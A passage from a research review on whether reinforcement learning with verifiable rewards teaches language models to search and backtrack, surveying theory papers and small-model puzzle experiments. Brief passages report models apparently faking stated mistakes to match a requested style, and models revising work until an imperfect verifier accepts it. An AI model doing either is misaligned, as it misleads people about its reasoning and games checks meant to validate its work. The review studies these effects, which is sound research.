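3. Keep walking. When a walk reaches a statement that is not on its record, mark that step as a hard one and stop the walk.
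4. Repeat from other starting points until the search has covered all the clusters.

The whole search takes about as much computation as solving one problem without it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the marked steps, which raises ε to near the largest value the theory allows and barely changes the rest of the model. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, goes further by shrinking each cluster to a single state. The small model then crosses between clusters in a number of steps proportional to K, however small ε was. A weaker model handles the easy steps.

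Kim and colleagues also prove that exploring locally is not enough for a harder task, in which the solver must report a value that only the hard steps change. A learner that sees only a finished path and its immediate surroundings cannot distinguish a link between clusters from an unlikely step within a cluster. It needs a number of queries exponential in K to do better than guessing.

This is a good account of why exploration during training can help, but a program outside the model runs the search. The trained model still takes random steps with no memory of where it has been. In Millidge's terms, it is an amortized optimizer because it has learned from the results of a search but does not run one itself.

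The reward also differs from RLVR's because it favors rare steps whether or not they lead to a right answer, and in a real trace a rare step may just be a mistake. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, keep the division into easy and hard steps but analyze RLVR itself, and they find the opposite tendency. Training favors a few paths that were already likely, and the model loses rare ones that are necessary for some problems. Leaving out easy problems helps to preserve the rare paths, as does penalizing drift from the base model. Ran-Milo and colleagues found easy problems indispensable, but the two results may be compatible if easy problems help learning start and later narrow the range of paths.

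### Learning to back out of a dead end

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) bears more directly on whether outcome rewards can teach backtracking. Its model moves through a graph with W branches that all start at one fork. Each branch contains K "diamonds", which are pairs of points joined by L parallel edges, and ends in a leaf. One leaf is the target, and the others are dead ends.

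Each move the model makes depends only on its previous move, including that move's direction. The model has learned the map in pretraining, so at every point it picks at random among the available edges, including the one it arrived by. Wei and Kim compare two ways of training it further. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on shortest paths to the leaves. RLVR has it keep moving until it reaches the target, then gives it a reward of 1 minus a penalty for the length of the route.

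Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to keep going forward once it is going forward. It doesn't change how the model behaves on the way back, because shortest paths never go back. Suppose L is 5 and the model is returning from a dead end. At the near side of each diamond, one edge leads out and five lead back in, so the model continues outward with probability 1/6. Otherwise it turns around and, because it has learned never to stop before the end of the branch, goes all the way back to the dead end and has to start again.

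RLVR trains on searches the model generates itself, including their dead ends. Because the length penalty reduces the reward with every reversal, the model learns to keep going in whichever direction it is heading. Early in training, updates may shift the probability of some backward moves in the middle of a branch the wrong way, because a model moving backward there could be retreating from a dead end or could have turned around by accident on the way in. This ambiguity disappears as accidental turns become rare.

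The table gives the average number of moves from a dead end back to the fork when L is 5. The figures for fine-tuning come from Wei and Kim's recurrence, and the others follow from the set-up.

| Diamonds per branch | Pretrained model | After fine-tuning on shortest paths | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87 | 1,580 | 7 |
| 4 | 145 | 11,432 | 9 |

In general, the RLVR model reaches the target in time proportional to WK, while the fine-tuned model takes time proportional to WLᴷ. This exponential gap arises partly because imitating perfect solutions made the model worse than it was after pretraining.

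The gap comes more from the training examples than from the learning algorithm. If the base model imitates the RLVR model's traces, including the dead ends, it becomes just as efficient. In experiments on real puzzles, however, imitating search traces sometimes fails. A program that stops the fine-tuned model from repeating a move also brings it down to WKL, with no further training.

It is hard to say whether the result supports the search view or the elicitation view. The pretrained model already retreated from dead ends some of the time, and RLVR only raised the probability that it would. Under a strict reading of the origin test, this is elicitation, but the higher probability turns a slow random walk into an efficient procedure.

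The proof relies on several assumptions that remove much of the difficulty of search. The model never has to detect that it has failed, because a leaf has only one exit and the verifier stops the run at the target. In a real trace, noticing that an approach has failed is often the difficult part. The model also keeps no record of which branches it has tried, so at the fork it may go straight back into the one it just left, and its choices don't depend on which target it has been given. Since every run eventually reaches the target, all of the learning comes from the length penalty. DeepSeek's rewards for R1-Zero had no such penalty, only a cap on length. Wei and Kim expect a cap to work similarly but do not analyze it.

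### When the reward strengthens the wrong step

Outcome rewards can also teach the wrong intermediate steps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out when this happens for a model that already has a fixed set of operations and must learn which one to apply at each step. For each operation and step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

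$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{the model chooses this operation here})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{it chooses another})}$$

Training changes the operation's score in proportion to 1 − 1/ρ, so the operation becomes more likely when ρ is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1.

In their smallest example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits, each 1 or 2. The model can't make its choice depend on the prompt. The verifier always accepts "1, 1", accepts "2, 2" only when the prompt is 1, and never accepts a mixture. The right method is therefore to write 1 both times, but writing 2 both times works half the time.

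Let p be the probability that the model writes 1 at each step. If it starts with 1, it succeeds when the next digit is also 1, which has probability p. If it starts with 2, it needs another 2 and a lucky prompt, which together have probability (1 − p)/2. So the ratio for the correct first step is

$$\rho = \frac{p}{(1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1-p}$$

At p = 0.5 the ratio is 2, and training leads the model to the correct method and 100% accuracy. At p = 0.2 the ratio is 0.5, so training makes the correct step rarer until the model always writes "2, 2". The threshold between these outcomes is p = 1/3. The two models start with almost the same accuracy, 37.5% and 36%, and both improve. The weaker model's reward rises from 36% to 50% even as it unlearns the correct method.

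The outcome can therefore depend on the base model, because a correct first step helps little if the model will probably get the next one wrong. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found similarly mixed results in small models trained on puzzles. On the harder puzzles, reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that had been absent before, but it also strengthened wrong ones.

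Barzilai and colleagues prove that RLVR learns the whole sequence if the correct operation has an advantage of at least 1 + α at every step throughout training. The number of training iterations grows roughly with the square of the sequence's length, and with 1 + 1/α. If each wrong step still leaves a 50% chance of recovering, α is at least 1 and learning is fast. The bad case is parity, where the answer is the product of an unknown subset of the d inputs, each 1 or −1. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so a nearly correct one does no better than the rest. With a base model that chooses at random, α is 1/2ᵈ⁻¹, or about one in 524,000 for 20 inputs.

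The same reasoning suggests that RLVR should have discouraged the small Qwen model from changing its approach, if d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's mathematics data are taken at face value. The model's accuracy with a shift was only 0.44 times its accuracy without one. This would fit with the failure of shifts to become more common. But the comparison is loose, since harder problems account for part of the gap and the theory doesn't include changes of approach. It assumes a fixed number of steps, each with one correct operation, and the model can't undo a step later. A real trace has no such list of operations, and how much a step helps depends on whether the model can notice and repair mistakes afterwards.

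### Search with a validator

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, doubt that ordinary outcome rewards will teach a model to search on hard problems, and propose training it to backtrack explicitly. They begin by observing that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. One of their examples is proving that no positive whole numbers a, b and c without common factors satisfy a² + b² = 6c².

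The solver gets stuck comparing the sizes of the two sides, so they return to the start and decide to compare remainders after division by some number k. Choosing k = 2 gives no contradiction, because a and b may both be odd, so the solver goes back only as far as the choice of k. Choosing k = 3 works. Squares leave remainder 0 or 1, and a and b cannot both be divisible by 3, so the left side leaves 1 or 2 while the right side leaves 0. Textbooks print only the k = 3 argument, so a model trained on them gets few examples of how to recover from failed attempts.

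Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that a model can learn such problems under two conditions. From any sound partial solution, it must produce a good next step with at least a fixed probability γ. It must also be able to learn, once a line of reasoning has gone wrong for long enough, to return to the last point from which a solution is still possible. Their algorithm, the Diligent Learner, begins with the final steps of known solutions and works backwards. At each stage the model proposes continuations, a validator checks them, and the failures become examples of when to backtrack and how far.

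If solutions have fewer than T steps and the model may try each step up to B times, the search needs at most (B − 1)(T − 1) backtracks to succeed with probability of at least 1 − 4δ, where

$$B = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(T/\delta)}{\gamma} \right\rceil$$

With γ = 0.2, T = 20 and δ = 0.025, B is 34, and the model finds a solution at least 90% of the time with no more than 627 backtracks. Without backtracking, the chance of getting 18 steps in a row right at 20% each is about one in four trillion. The bound is so good because the model almost never goes back to the wrong place. The proof still works if the model fairly often goes back too short a distance, since that only adds some extra attempts, but going back too far has to be very rare because it discards correct steps.

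Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that a model trained with plain RLVR may never start learning. If a problem contains ten two-way choices that the model can only guess, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, and fewer than 2% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success to learn from. They also construct a path-finding problem in which a model trained on correct paths reaches a wrong endpoint and has no training examples of what to do there. They see no good reason for backtracking to emerge by itself.

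Wei and Kim's model learned to backtrack using only rewards, but it already turned around at dead ends before training. The disagreement therefore depends largely on what the base model can do. Liu and colleagues found that base models trained on the web already write some self-corrections, which makes them more like Wei and Kim's model in this respect. This does not establish whether they return to the right place often enough on hard problems.

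Researchers have begun to test both conditions. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, measured γ on logic problems that get harder with every step. In small models, γ fell faster than linearly with depth, while frontier models were partly robust. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, trained small models on failed branches as well as correct solutions. Compared with training on correct solutions alone, this raised the success rate by 72.7 percentage points on a graph with hidden dead ends, but by only 13 points on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks. Exact checkers supplied the labels in both cases.

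Most problems have no exact verifier, and a learned one may not be good enough. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a verifier can be accurate on typical traces and still fail when a model keeps revising its work until the verifier accepts it. The Diligent Learner also runs inside a program that removes each failed branch before the model continues. A reasoning model working in a single chain does not have this help.

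## Small models trained on puzzles whose search is known

Puzzles are a middle ground between proofs about what a simplified model would learn and real traces from o1 or R1, which come with no record of the search they should contain. A small transformer can learn to solve puzzles from text, and a short program can list every legal move. Researchers can therefore check each line the model writes, count the dead ends it visits and compare its route with that of an ordinary search algorithm.

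Researchers also control what the model reads in training. They can train one model on complete searches, failures included, and an identical model on only the finished solutions, to see what difference the failures make. But because the first model is taught to search, its success shows that a transformer can search in text, not that rewards for right answers would have led it to do so.

### Learning from the logs of search programs

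Several of these experiments build on Stream of Search, a 2024 project that taught a model to play Countdown by writing out its search. Gandhi and colleagues wrote 12 solvers based on two standard algorithms. Depth-first search follows one line of moves to its end before backing up, while breadth-first search compares the options at one level before going deeper. The solvers ranked options either by how far the sum of the remaining numbers was from the target or by how close the numbers were to the target's factors. Only about 57% of the 500,000 searches they produced reached the target.

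A transformer with 250 million parameters was trained from scratch on all 500,000 logs, and an identical one was trained on only the shortest solutions to the same puzzles. On puzzles with new inputs, the first model solved 51.27% and the second 25.73%, even though the first had seen 285,000 correct solutions and the second 500,000. The first model made mistakes in only about 0.8% of its moves between states, and about two arithmetic errors per trace. It did slightly worse than the average solver, but it had to work out the result of each move itself, which a program does for the solvers.

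To test whether the model was copying one of the solvers, Gandhi and colleagues counted the states its search shared with each solver's search and divided by the number of states in the longer of the two. The overlap was highest with a depth-first solver, at 0.57, and lowest with a breadth-first one, at 0.27, so the model was not reproducing any single solver. But a model that imitated a different solver on each puzzle would also overlap only partly with each, so the scores do not show that the model had its own strategy.

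Next, Gandhi and colleagues trained the model on its own output. One method was reinforcement learning that rewarded correctness and brevity. The other, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), trained the model to imitate its own traces that had reached the right answer. The resulting models solved 36% of the problems that the solvers had left unsolved. On the hardest problems, which none of the 12 solvers could do, the success rate rose only from about 1% to at most 4%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using known strategies more flexibly, and little from new ones.

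### The claim that large models search in context

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, applied the same idea to o1 and its rivals. Like Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, they point out that textbooks leave out the failed attempts behind a solution. For a hard problem, they argue, the real process looks more like

$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1, \dots, s_n, a)$$

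where $q$ is the question, $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the printed steps, $a$ is the answer, and the $z$'s are the explorations that nobody published. They call this hidden part the meta chain-of-thought. Their example is a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad about a line that rotates around a set of points. The solution takes a few sentences, but its first step makes little sense until one knows how the argument ends, and only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it.

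Xiang and colleagues claim that reasoning models search in context by writing out the $z$'s. They argue partly by analogy with small models. In maze experiments by Lehnert and colleagues, a model trained only on solutions matched one trained on search logs when the mazes were small, but fell behind as they grew. On a set of competition problems, o1's lead over ordinary models also grew with difficulty. The Stream of Search model's success rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it could write, as o1's did in OpenAI's chart.

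The rest of their case comes from reading traces. In a published o1 trace, they found abrupt jumps, returns to earlier points and repeated steps. The trace resembled logs they had made by running a tree search with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They guessed that OpenAI had used such logs in training, and they thought reinforcement learning alone was unlikely to produce this kind of reasoning in the models of the time. R1-Zero counts against their view of reinforcement learning, because it learned without any example traces.

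Xiang and colleagues found that a model can easily pick up the outward signs of search. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to seven wrong solutions followed by a right one for each problem. The model learned to make more attempts on harder problems, averaging 2.45 on the easiest level of MATH and 5.84 on the hardest, but its accuracy improved by only 2%. They also prompted ordinary models to think aloud and verify their work. Under a plain prompt, fewer than 0.5% of solutions contained a phrase such as "I made a mistake". Under the most demanding prompt, 25.67% of Llama 3.1 70B's solutions did. The answers got longer but not consistently more accurate, and the researchers suspect that the models were faking mistakes to match the requested style.

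They also consider it clear that training makes search more efficient, but find only weak evidence that it lets a model solve classes of problems it could not solve before. In one code-generation study they cite, reinforcement learning improved a 70-billion-parameter model's performance by only about 5% when it was allowed 100 attempts per problem. The trained model was also levelling off, while the original was still improving with more attempts.

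### One long search against many short answers

The Stream of Search comparison was uneven because the model that wrote out its searches used far more test-time compute than the model that gave one short answer. To correct this, Qin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. For each puzzle, a *backtracking model* learned from complete depth-first logs, and a *direct model* learned only from the solutions in those logs. The Sudoku boards were hard, with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. The solver that generated the Sudoku logs used seven common human techniques to rule out digits, then guessed, and backed up when a guess failed. It solved about 98% of its boards, while the Countdown solver solved 57% of its puzzles.

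At test time, the backtracking model wrote one chain of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model wrote $N$ separate answers, and a program counted the puzzle as solved if any of them was right. Qin and colleagues matched the two by the number of arithmetic operations. For $N$ answers of $T$ tokens each, this is roughly

$$N L \left( cT + d\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $c$ is a fixed cost per token and $d$ is the width of the network. The second term grows with the square of the length, because every new token has to take in all the earlier ones. With the dimensions of the 17-million-parameter model, one chain of 4,096 tokens costs about as much as 11 answers of 512 tokens, not 8.

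Given equal compute, the direct model beat the backtracking model on Countdown at every budget but did worse on Sudoku. The direct model's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, while the backtracking model's flattened. A model that only guesses repeatedly can therefore produce the curve that looked like a sign of search in Xiang and colleagues' analogy.

The set-up helps the direct model because checking its answers with a program takes almost no compute. When Qin and colleagues took the model's most common Countdown answer without the checker, it did about as well as with a single try. On problems whose answers are hard to check, many short answers might do worse than one long chain of thought.

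They found that the backtracking model did poorly on Countdown partly because it learned the solver's inefficient searches. It tended to visit many dead ends on the same puzzles where the solver had. The direct model, which had never seen a search, solved most of the puzzles it could solve within ten tries. Training the backtracking model on a mixture of 32 search strategies brought it close to the limit set by its examples, but it still did not overtake the direct model. Increasing the model size from 3 million to 144 million parameters improved the direct model on Countdown but not the backtracking model. On Sudoku, where the solver's logs were much better than any of the models, both kinds of model improved with size.

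The second reason is that the logs spelled out too much. A model that learns to write every step does not learn to do any of them internally. Qin and colleagues therefore removed one intermediate step from each line of search and trained another model on the shortened logs. The original model had solved 102 of the 200 test puzzles. The new one solved 83 of those and 41 others, or 124 in total, about as many as the direct model. A larger model's trace that skips steps can therefore reflect a better search than one that shows them all.

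Depth seems to explain much of the difference between the two puzzles. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three moves, but a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill. Qin and colleagues made a deeper Countdown by chaining two puzzles, so that the player had to reach an intermediate number before the target. This shrank the direct model's lead, and at some budgets the backtracking model did better. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells, which narrowed the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters but had no clear effect at 17 million. These results fit the theory, in which starting afresh almost never succeeds once the number of steps is large.

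After reinforcement learning with GRPO on Countdown puzzles the models had already seen, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles at full length, and its dead ends no longer followed the teacher's pattern. The direct model now solved a little over 40% on the first try, more than any hand-written strategy could in as few tokens, but its answers became so similar that further tries hardly helped.

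The backtracking model overtook its teacher, which is the best evidence in these experiments that rewards can improve a written search beyond what the model has imitated. Xiang and colleagues had seen no such improvement in the earlier Stream of Search results. But the teacher was easy to beat. It discarded any branch whose remaining numbers added up to something too far from the target, so it sometimes threw away the only solution. A program that tried all 1,152 paths would solve every puzzle that has an answer. Qin and colleagues also measured the new strategy only by how many dead ends the model visited before solving each puzzle. Fewer dead ends could mean that the model had learned a better way to search (direct optimization, in Millidge's terms) or that it had learned better first guesses and kept the old way of searching (amortized optimization).

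### What a model must already do

Qin and colleagues' models were trained on only one puzzle. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) instead started with two ordinary pretrained models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and trained each on Countdown with the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both began with low scores. Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate around step 30, and it finished at about 60%, while Llama finished at about 30%.

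The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count four habits in the models' text: checking a result (verification), giving up an approach that fails (backtracking), setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. Even Llama-3.1-70B, with more than 20 times as many parameters, rarely backtracked.

A correlation between two models proves little, so the researchers changed the habits directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown traces that displayed chosen habits, and trained the models to imitate these before reinforcement learning. After priming with traces that included backtracking, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. As controls, the researchers primed models with either empty chains of thought or placeholder text as long as the real traces. Llama stayed at about 30–35% with both controls,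 so longer output alone did not help. The empty chains also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it had started with.

During reinforcement learning, the model that had learned all four habits began to backtrack and verify more and to use the other two habits less, because the reward favored the habits that worked on this puzzle. To add the habits less artificially, Gandhi and colleagues filtered a collection of mathematical web pages for text that showed the four habits and continued Llama's pretraining on it. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen.

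This supports the elicitation view of RLVR, since the reward could strengthen only what the model already did. It also fits the theoretical results on backtracking, which depended on what the base model could already do. Qwen, like Wei and Kim's model, already backtracked sometimes, while Llama stopped improving until it was given examples of backtracking.

Late in training, Qwen also stopped commenting on its attempts. It had earlier written remarks such as 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high", but now it just tried one combination after another until one worked. Counting reflective words, as DeepSeek did, would have shown a decline in reflection, although the model was still generating and testing candidates.

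### How many wrong turns to show

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of backtracking in the training traces. To make each trace, they took a solved puzzle and inserted a fixed number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last good position. They trained three models to imitate these traces, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The tasks were Countdown with four to six numbers, Sudoku with 30 to 60 empty cells, and ARC-1D, in which the model infers a rule from examples and applies it to a row of numbers. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved on the first try.

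| Task and model | No wrong turns | One | Two (five for Sudoku) | Three (ten for Sudoku) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-1D, Qwen 3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| ARC-1D, Qwen 7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| ARC-1D, Llama 3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown, Qwen 3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown, Qwen 7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown, Llama 3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
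| Sudoku, Qwen 3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku, Qwen 7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku, Llama 3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the training examples. The Countdown result is solid, since one wrong turn was best for all three models and for a newer one, Qwen3.5-2B. The Sudoku results are less reliable. The smaller Qwen model scored 28.9% with five wrong turns but zero with one or ten, which looks more like unstable training than a smooth effect of difficulty.

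The wrong turns in these traces are also planned, since the program that wrote the traces started with the solution and the number of mistakes to include. By Nwadike and colleagues' definition, such a trace does not record a search, because nothing the program found along the way affected when it turned back or stopped. The examples still helped on Countdown and Sudoku. They seem to have taught the models to turn back, and reinforcement learning could then teach them when to do so.

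Without such examples, the rewards had less effect. In most tasks, the smaller Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning alone wrote solutions without backtracking. On Countdown it sometimes backtracked, but tended to redo the whole calculation instead of finding the mistake. On Sudoku its reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given for putting its answer in the right format. It never solved a board, so there were no correct solutions for the training to reinforce.

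### Training on spoiled traces

If models can learn from staged mistakes, it may matter more that the examples look like a search than that their content is correct. Gandhi and colleagues tested this in the priming study by training Llama only on traces that showed the four habits but ended in a wrong answer. After reinforcement learning, the model did as well as one trained on correct traces. Gandhi and colleagues relate this to an earlier finding by Li and colleagues (2025) that models can learn from corrupted traces.

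Cai and colleagues found much the same with text that the model had written itself. They sorted its traces by whether they reached the right answer and trained a separate model on each group before reinforcement learning. On all but one of the tasks they compared, the scores of the two models rose or fell together. But when they paired each puzzle in their best backtracking examples with a trace written for a different puzzle, reinforcement learning almost stopped working. On Countdown and ARC-1D, the reward rose a little over the first 60 to 80 updates and then stalled.

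The shuffled traces matched the good ones in format, length and phrasing, so looking like a search was not enough. The wrong-answer traces, unlike the shuffled ones, still contained work on the puzzle at hand. A Countdown trace that never reaches the target can contain dozens of correct sums and correct rejections, and a model can learn to search from those. Success with "incorrect" examples is therefore weaker evidence for the surface view than it first appears.

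The shuffling experiment taught the model to ignore the question, which would ruin almost any later training. It therefore shows that the link between question and trace matters at the start, but it doesn't show that each step in the finished model's trace contributes to its answer.

An experiment on code generation suggests that some of the benefit of revising comes just from trying again. Xiang and colleagues describe work by Gehring and colleagues in which a model writes a program, sees the results of running it and revises. After reinforcement learning, the model's later attempts improved on its earlier ones even when the researchers replaced the results with those for an unrelated problem. The improvement was smaller than with the true results, so the model did use them.

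### A search that models copied only in form

The most discouraging results come from *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026). Patel entered a public competition to train a 30-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-3-Nano, on nine kinds of puzzle. Entrants could train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model, and the model had 7,680 tokens for each answer. Patel wrote a solver for each kind of puzzle, turned its steps into text and trained the adapter to imitate them. On four tasks that need only a lookup or a direct calculation, such as writing a number in Roman numerals, the model got about 99% or more of the answers right.

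The hard task was the cryptarithm. The model is given several equations in which symbols replace the digits, and must work out the result of a new one. It isn't told which symbol stands for which digit, which operation each operator sign represents, or whether the numbers are written forwards or backwards. No single equation determines any of these, so the solver has to guess an assignment, test it against all the equations and back up when it fails. Patel's solver answered 71% of the puzzles, and about a quarter were ambiguous. A program that made only forced deductions, without guessing, solved 1 of 659.

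The trained models solved between 1% and 7% of the cryptarithms. Patel tried eleven ways of writing out the search, as well as reinforcement learning and training on the model's own successes. Reinforcement learning worked on an easy version in which the operation only joined strings of symbols, but on real cryptarithms the average reward was between 0.000 and 0.004, so there were almost no successful attempts to reinforce.

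To see what went wrong, Patel checked 7,566 lines from 100 traces. In the lines that eliminate candidates, the arithmetic was right 97–100% of the time, but the verdict followed from the arithmetic only 16–57% of the time. The model had learned the phrase for rejecting a candidate but not when to use it. In one line, for example, it needed a product ending in 4, computed that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and concluded that none of its candidates matched.

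Patel blames imitation training. In training, the model always continues a correct trace, so the phrase always appears where it belongs, and the model can learn to predict it well without checking the numbers. When the model continues its own text, it writes the phrase where it does not belong. The training error fell almost to zero while the test score did not change. With the traces that narrated the backtracking step by step, the models also had no reliable record of what they had tried, and 64–72% of their attempts looped until they ran out of tokens.

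The text contains proposed candidates, calculations and rejections, but the rejections often don't depend on the calculations, which is exactly what the surface view describes. In those cases, the evaluation step in this report's definition of search is missing.

Patel then gave the model part of the answer. The model solved 3% of the puzzles with none of the symbols revealed, 4.8% with half revealed, and 57.1% with all revealed. So it could do most of what the puzzle required once it no longer had to search. The failure with half the symbols revealed is more striking, because knowing five of the ten digits leaves only 120 ways to assign the rest, though the model still has to find the operations. But this test used only 42 puzzles, so 4.8% means it solved two.

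Patel also had a success with the bit-manipulation task, in which the model sees pairs of eight-digit binary strings and has to find the logical rule that turns one into the other. Traces that Patel wrote by hand gave only about 5% accuracy. Their calculations were correct, but they jumped to the right rule because Patel already knew it. Patel then used STaR, letting a weakly trained model try the puzzles and training it on its own correct traces. Accuracy rose from 52.6% to 67.8% in two rounds, and the share of answers cut off by the token limit fell from 18.6% to 0.2%. The model's own successful searches were short and, unlike the hand-written ones, contained only steps that it could carry out. Accuracy still fell as the search grew, from 88% on rules that use one transformed copy of the input to 50% on rules that use three.

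Patel's title claims more than the evidence supports. The models in Stream of Search and in Qin and colleagues' work did learn to search from written logs. But Countdown is much easier to search this way, because each line can hold the entire state, the final check is a single comparison, and there are only 1,152 paths. A cryptarithm in this competition can have about 50 billion combinations of digits and operations. The earlier experiments also trained every weight of a network that had nothing else to learn, while Patel trained an adapter with about 3% of the model's weights. Patel's results come from one benchmark, with one training run for each setting.

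Patel repeated the cryptarithm training on three other models, with 3 to 21 billion parameters, and none solved more than 4% of the puzzles. Two much larger models solved at most 5% without extra training. One of them, Nemotron-Super, ran out of tokens on every puzzle, so its score reflects the token limit as much as its ability. None of these experiments tested a leading reasoning model that could think for as long as it needed.

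The winning entry in the competition got around the problem by training the model to memorize a precomputed catalog of 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols, with the digits and operations that could produce each one. For a new puzzle, the model picks the equation with the fewest possible combinations of digits and operations, recalls them, and tests them one by one against the other equations. This is still search, though in a much smaller space, because the model rejects combinations that conflict with other equations and goes on to the next. As in AlphaGo, what the model has learned narrows the options it searches. Patel, however, calls the method memorization and verification, not search.

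### Marking the way back

Patel's models lost track of what they had tried. A different experiment suggests that the way traces are written makes keeping track unnecessarily hard. When a model writes "let me try a different approach", it usually does not specify which earlier point it is returning to, so it has to work that out from the text each time. In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) made this explicit by numbering every state in the trace and having each new move begin with the number of the state it started from. They changed nothing else about the search.

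Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, on Blocks World (restacking blocks), navigation on a grid with obstacles, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. The model first learned to imitate the logs of a search program, then was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a reward that fell slightly for every extra move it tried. For comparison, they trained the same model to score single moves and had an outside program run the search with those scores. The scoring model has no record of what has already failed, so a model that can read its whole trace should have an advantage.

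| Task | Measure | Without numbers | With numbers | Outside program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | Solved | 97.3% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| | Moves tried | 8.25 | 7.31 | 8.56 |
| Navigation | Solved | 94.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| | Moves tried | 14.80 | 14.28 | 16.99 |
| Sokoban | Solved | 85.9% | 89.6% | 99.1% |
| | Moves tried | 63.54 | 52.82 | 64.08 |

Without the numbers, the model solved fewer puzzles than the outside program on all three tasks, although it tried slightly fewer moves. With them, it matched the program on two tasks and tried the fewest moves on all three. It still lagged on Sokoban, where it has to work out the new positions of the player and boxes after every move, while the outside program is given these positions. When Kang and colleagues blocked illegal moves, the model's success rate on Sokoban rose to 98.9%.

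On Sokoban, the numbers raised the success rate by helping the model read its trace correctly, not by helping it find the goal more often. After searching, the model has to read the winning moves back out of its trace and list them as a plan. In 71% of its failures without the numbers, the trace contained a route to the goal, but the model listed the wrong moves. Counting those cases along with its successes, the model had found a route in about 96% of the puzzles without the numbers and about 94% with them. The search did take fewer moves with the numbers.

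The distinction between finding a solution and reporting it matters for the use test, because a wrong answer after a long trace does not show that the search was fake. The model may have found the right answer and then failed to report it. Xiang and colleagues saw DeepSeek's reasoning model do this once, when it reached the correct result, 448, in its chain of thought but answered 1,792.

Kang and colleagues' first navigation logs omitted moves into a wall, and the model failed to learn a valid search from them, with or without the numbers. It learned once the logs listed each blocked move. The researchers suspect that the omissions made the order of the remaining moves look arbitrary, because the search program's rule of thumb often favored a missing move. Qin and colleagues' model, by contrast, did better when its logs left out a step. A small model can compute a single Countdown step without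 writing it out, but it can't so easily infer why a search passed over its most promising move.

These small models work on puzzles where every state has an exact description. A half-finished proof has no such description, and two lines of argument may share only some steps, so it is less clear what a model should number. Still, a reasoning model that returns to an idea it has already rejected may have the same trouble as the small models that did not number their states. It could be searching but keeping poor records, and its text would then look much like that of a model that is not searching at all.

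## Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning

In the puzzle experiments, the effect of reinforcement learning depended heavily on what the starting model could already do. For reasoning models with public weights, researchers can check this directly with the origin test, usually by comparing the pass@k of the base and trained models.

### How pass@k works

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is right. Drawing k answers once and checking them would give only a yes or no for each problem, and the result would change from run to run. Researchers instead draw a larger number of answers, n, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k from the n would include a correct one:

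$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose a model gets 2 of 16 answers to a problem right. There are 1,820 ways to pick four of the 16, and 1,001 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820 = 0.45. The same method gives 0.125 for pass@1 and about 0.77 for pass@8. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Putting the observed success rate p = 2/16 into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 0.41 for pass@4, and this shortcut tends to underestimate. A benchmark score is the average over all problems.

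Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@k at large k measures how many problems it can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions. If a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises from 2% to 45% while pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

If the base model solves as many problems as the trained model when both get enough samples, this suggests that training made solutions more likely without making new ones reachable. Whether a solution counts as reachable depends on the number of samples, though, since even randomly generated text would eventually include a correct proof.

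### Base models catch up

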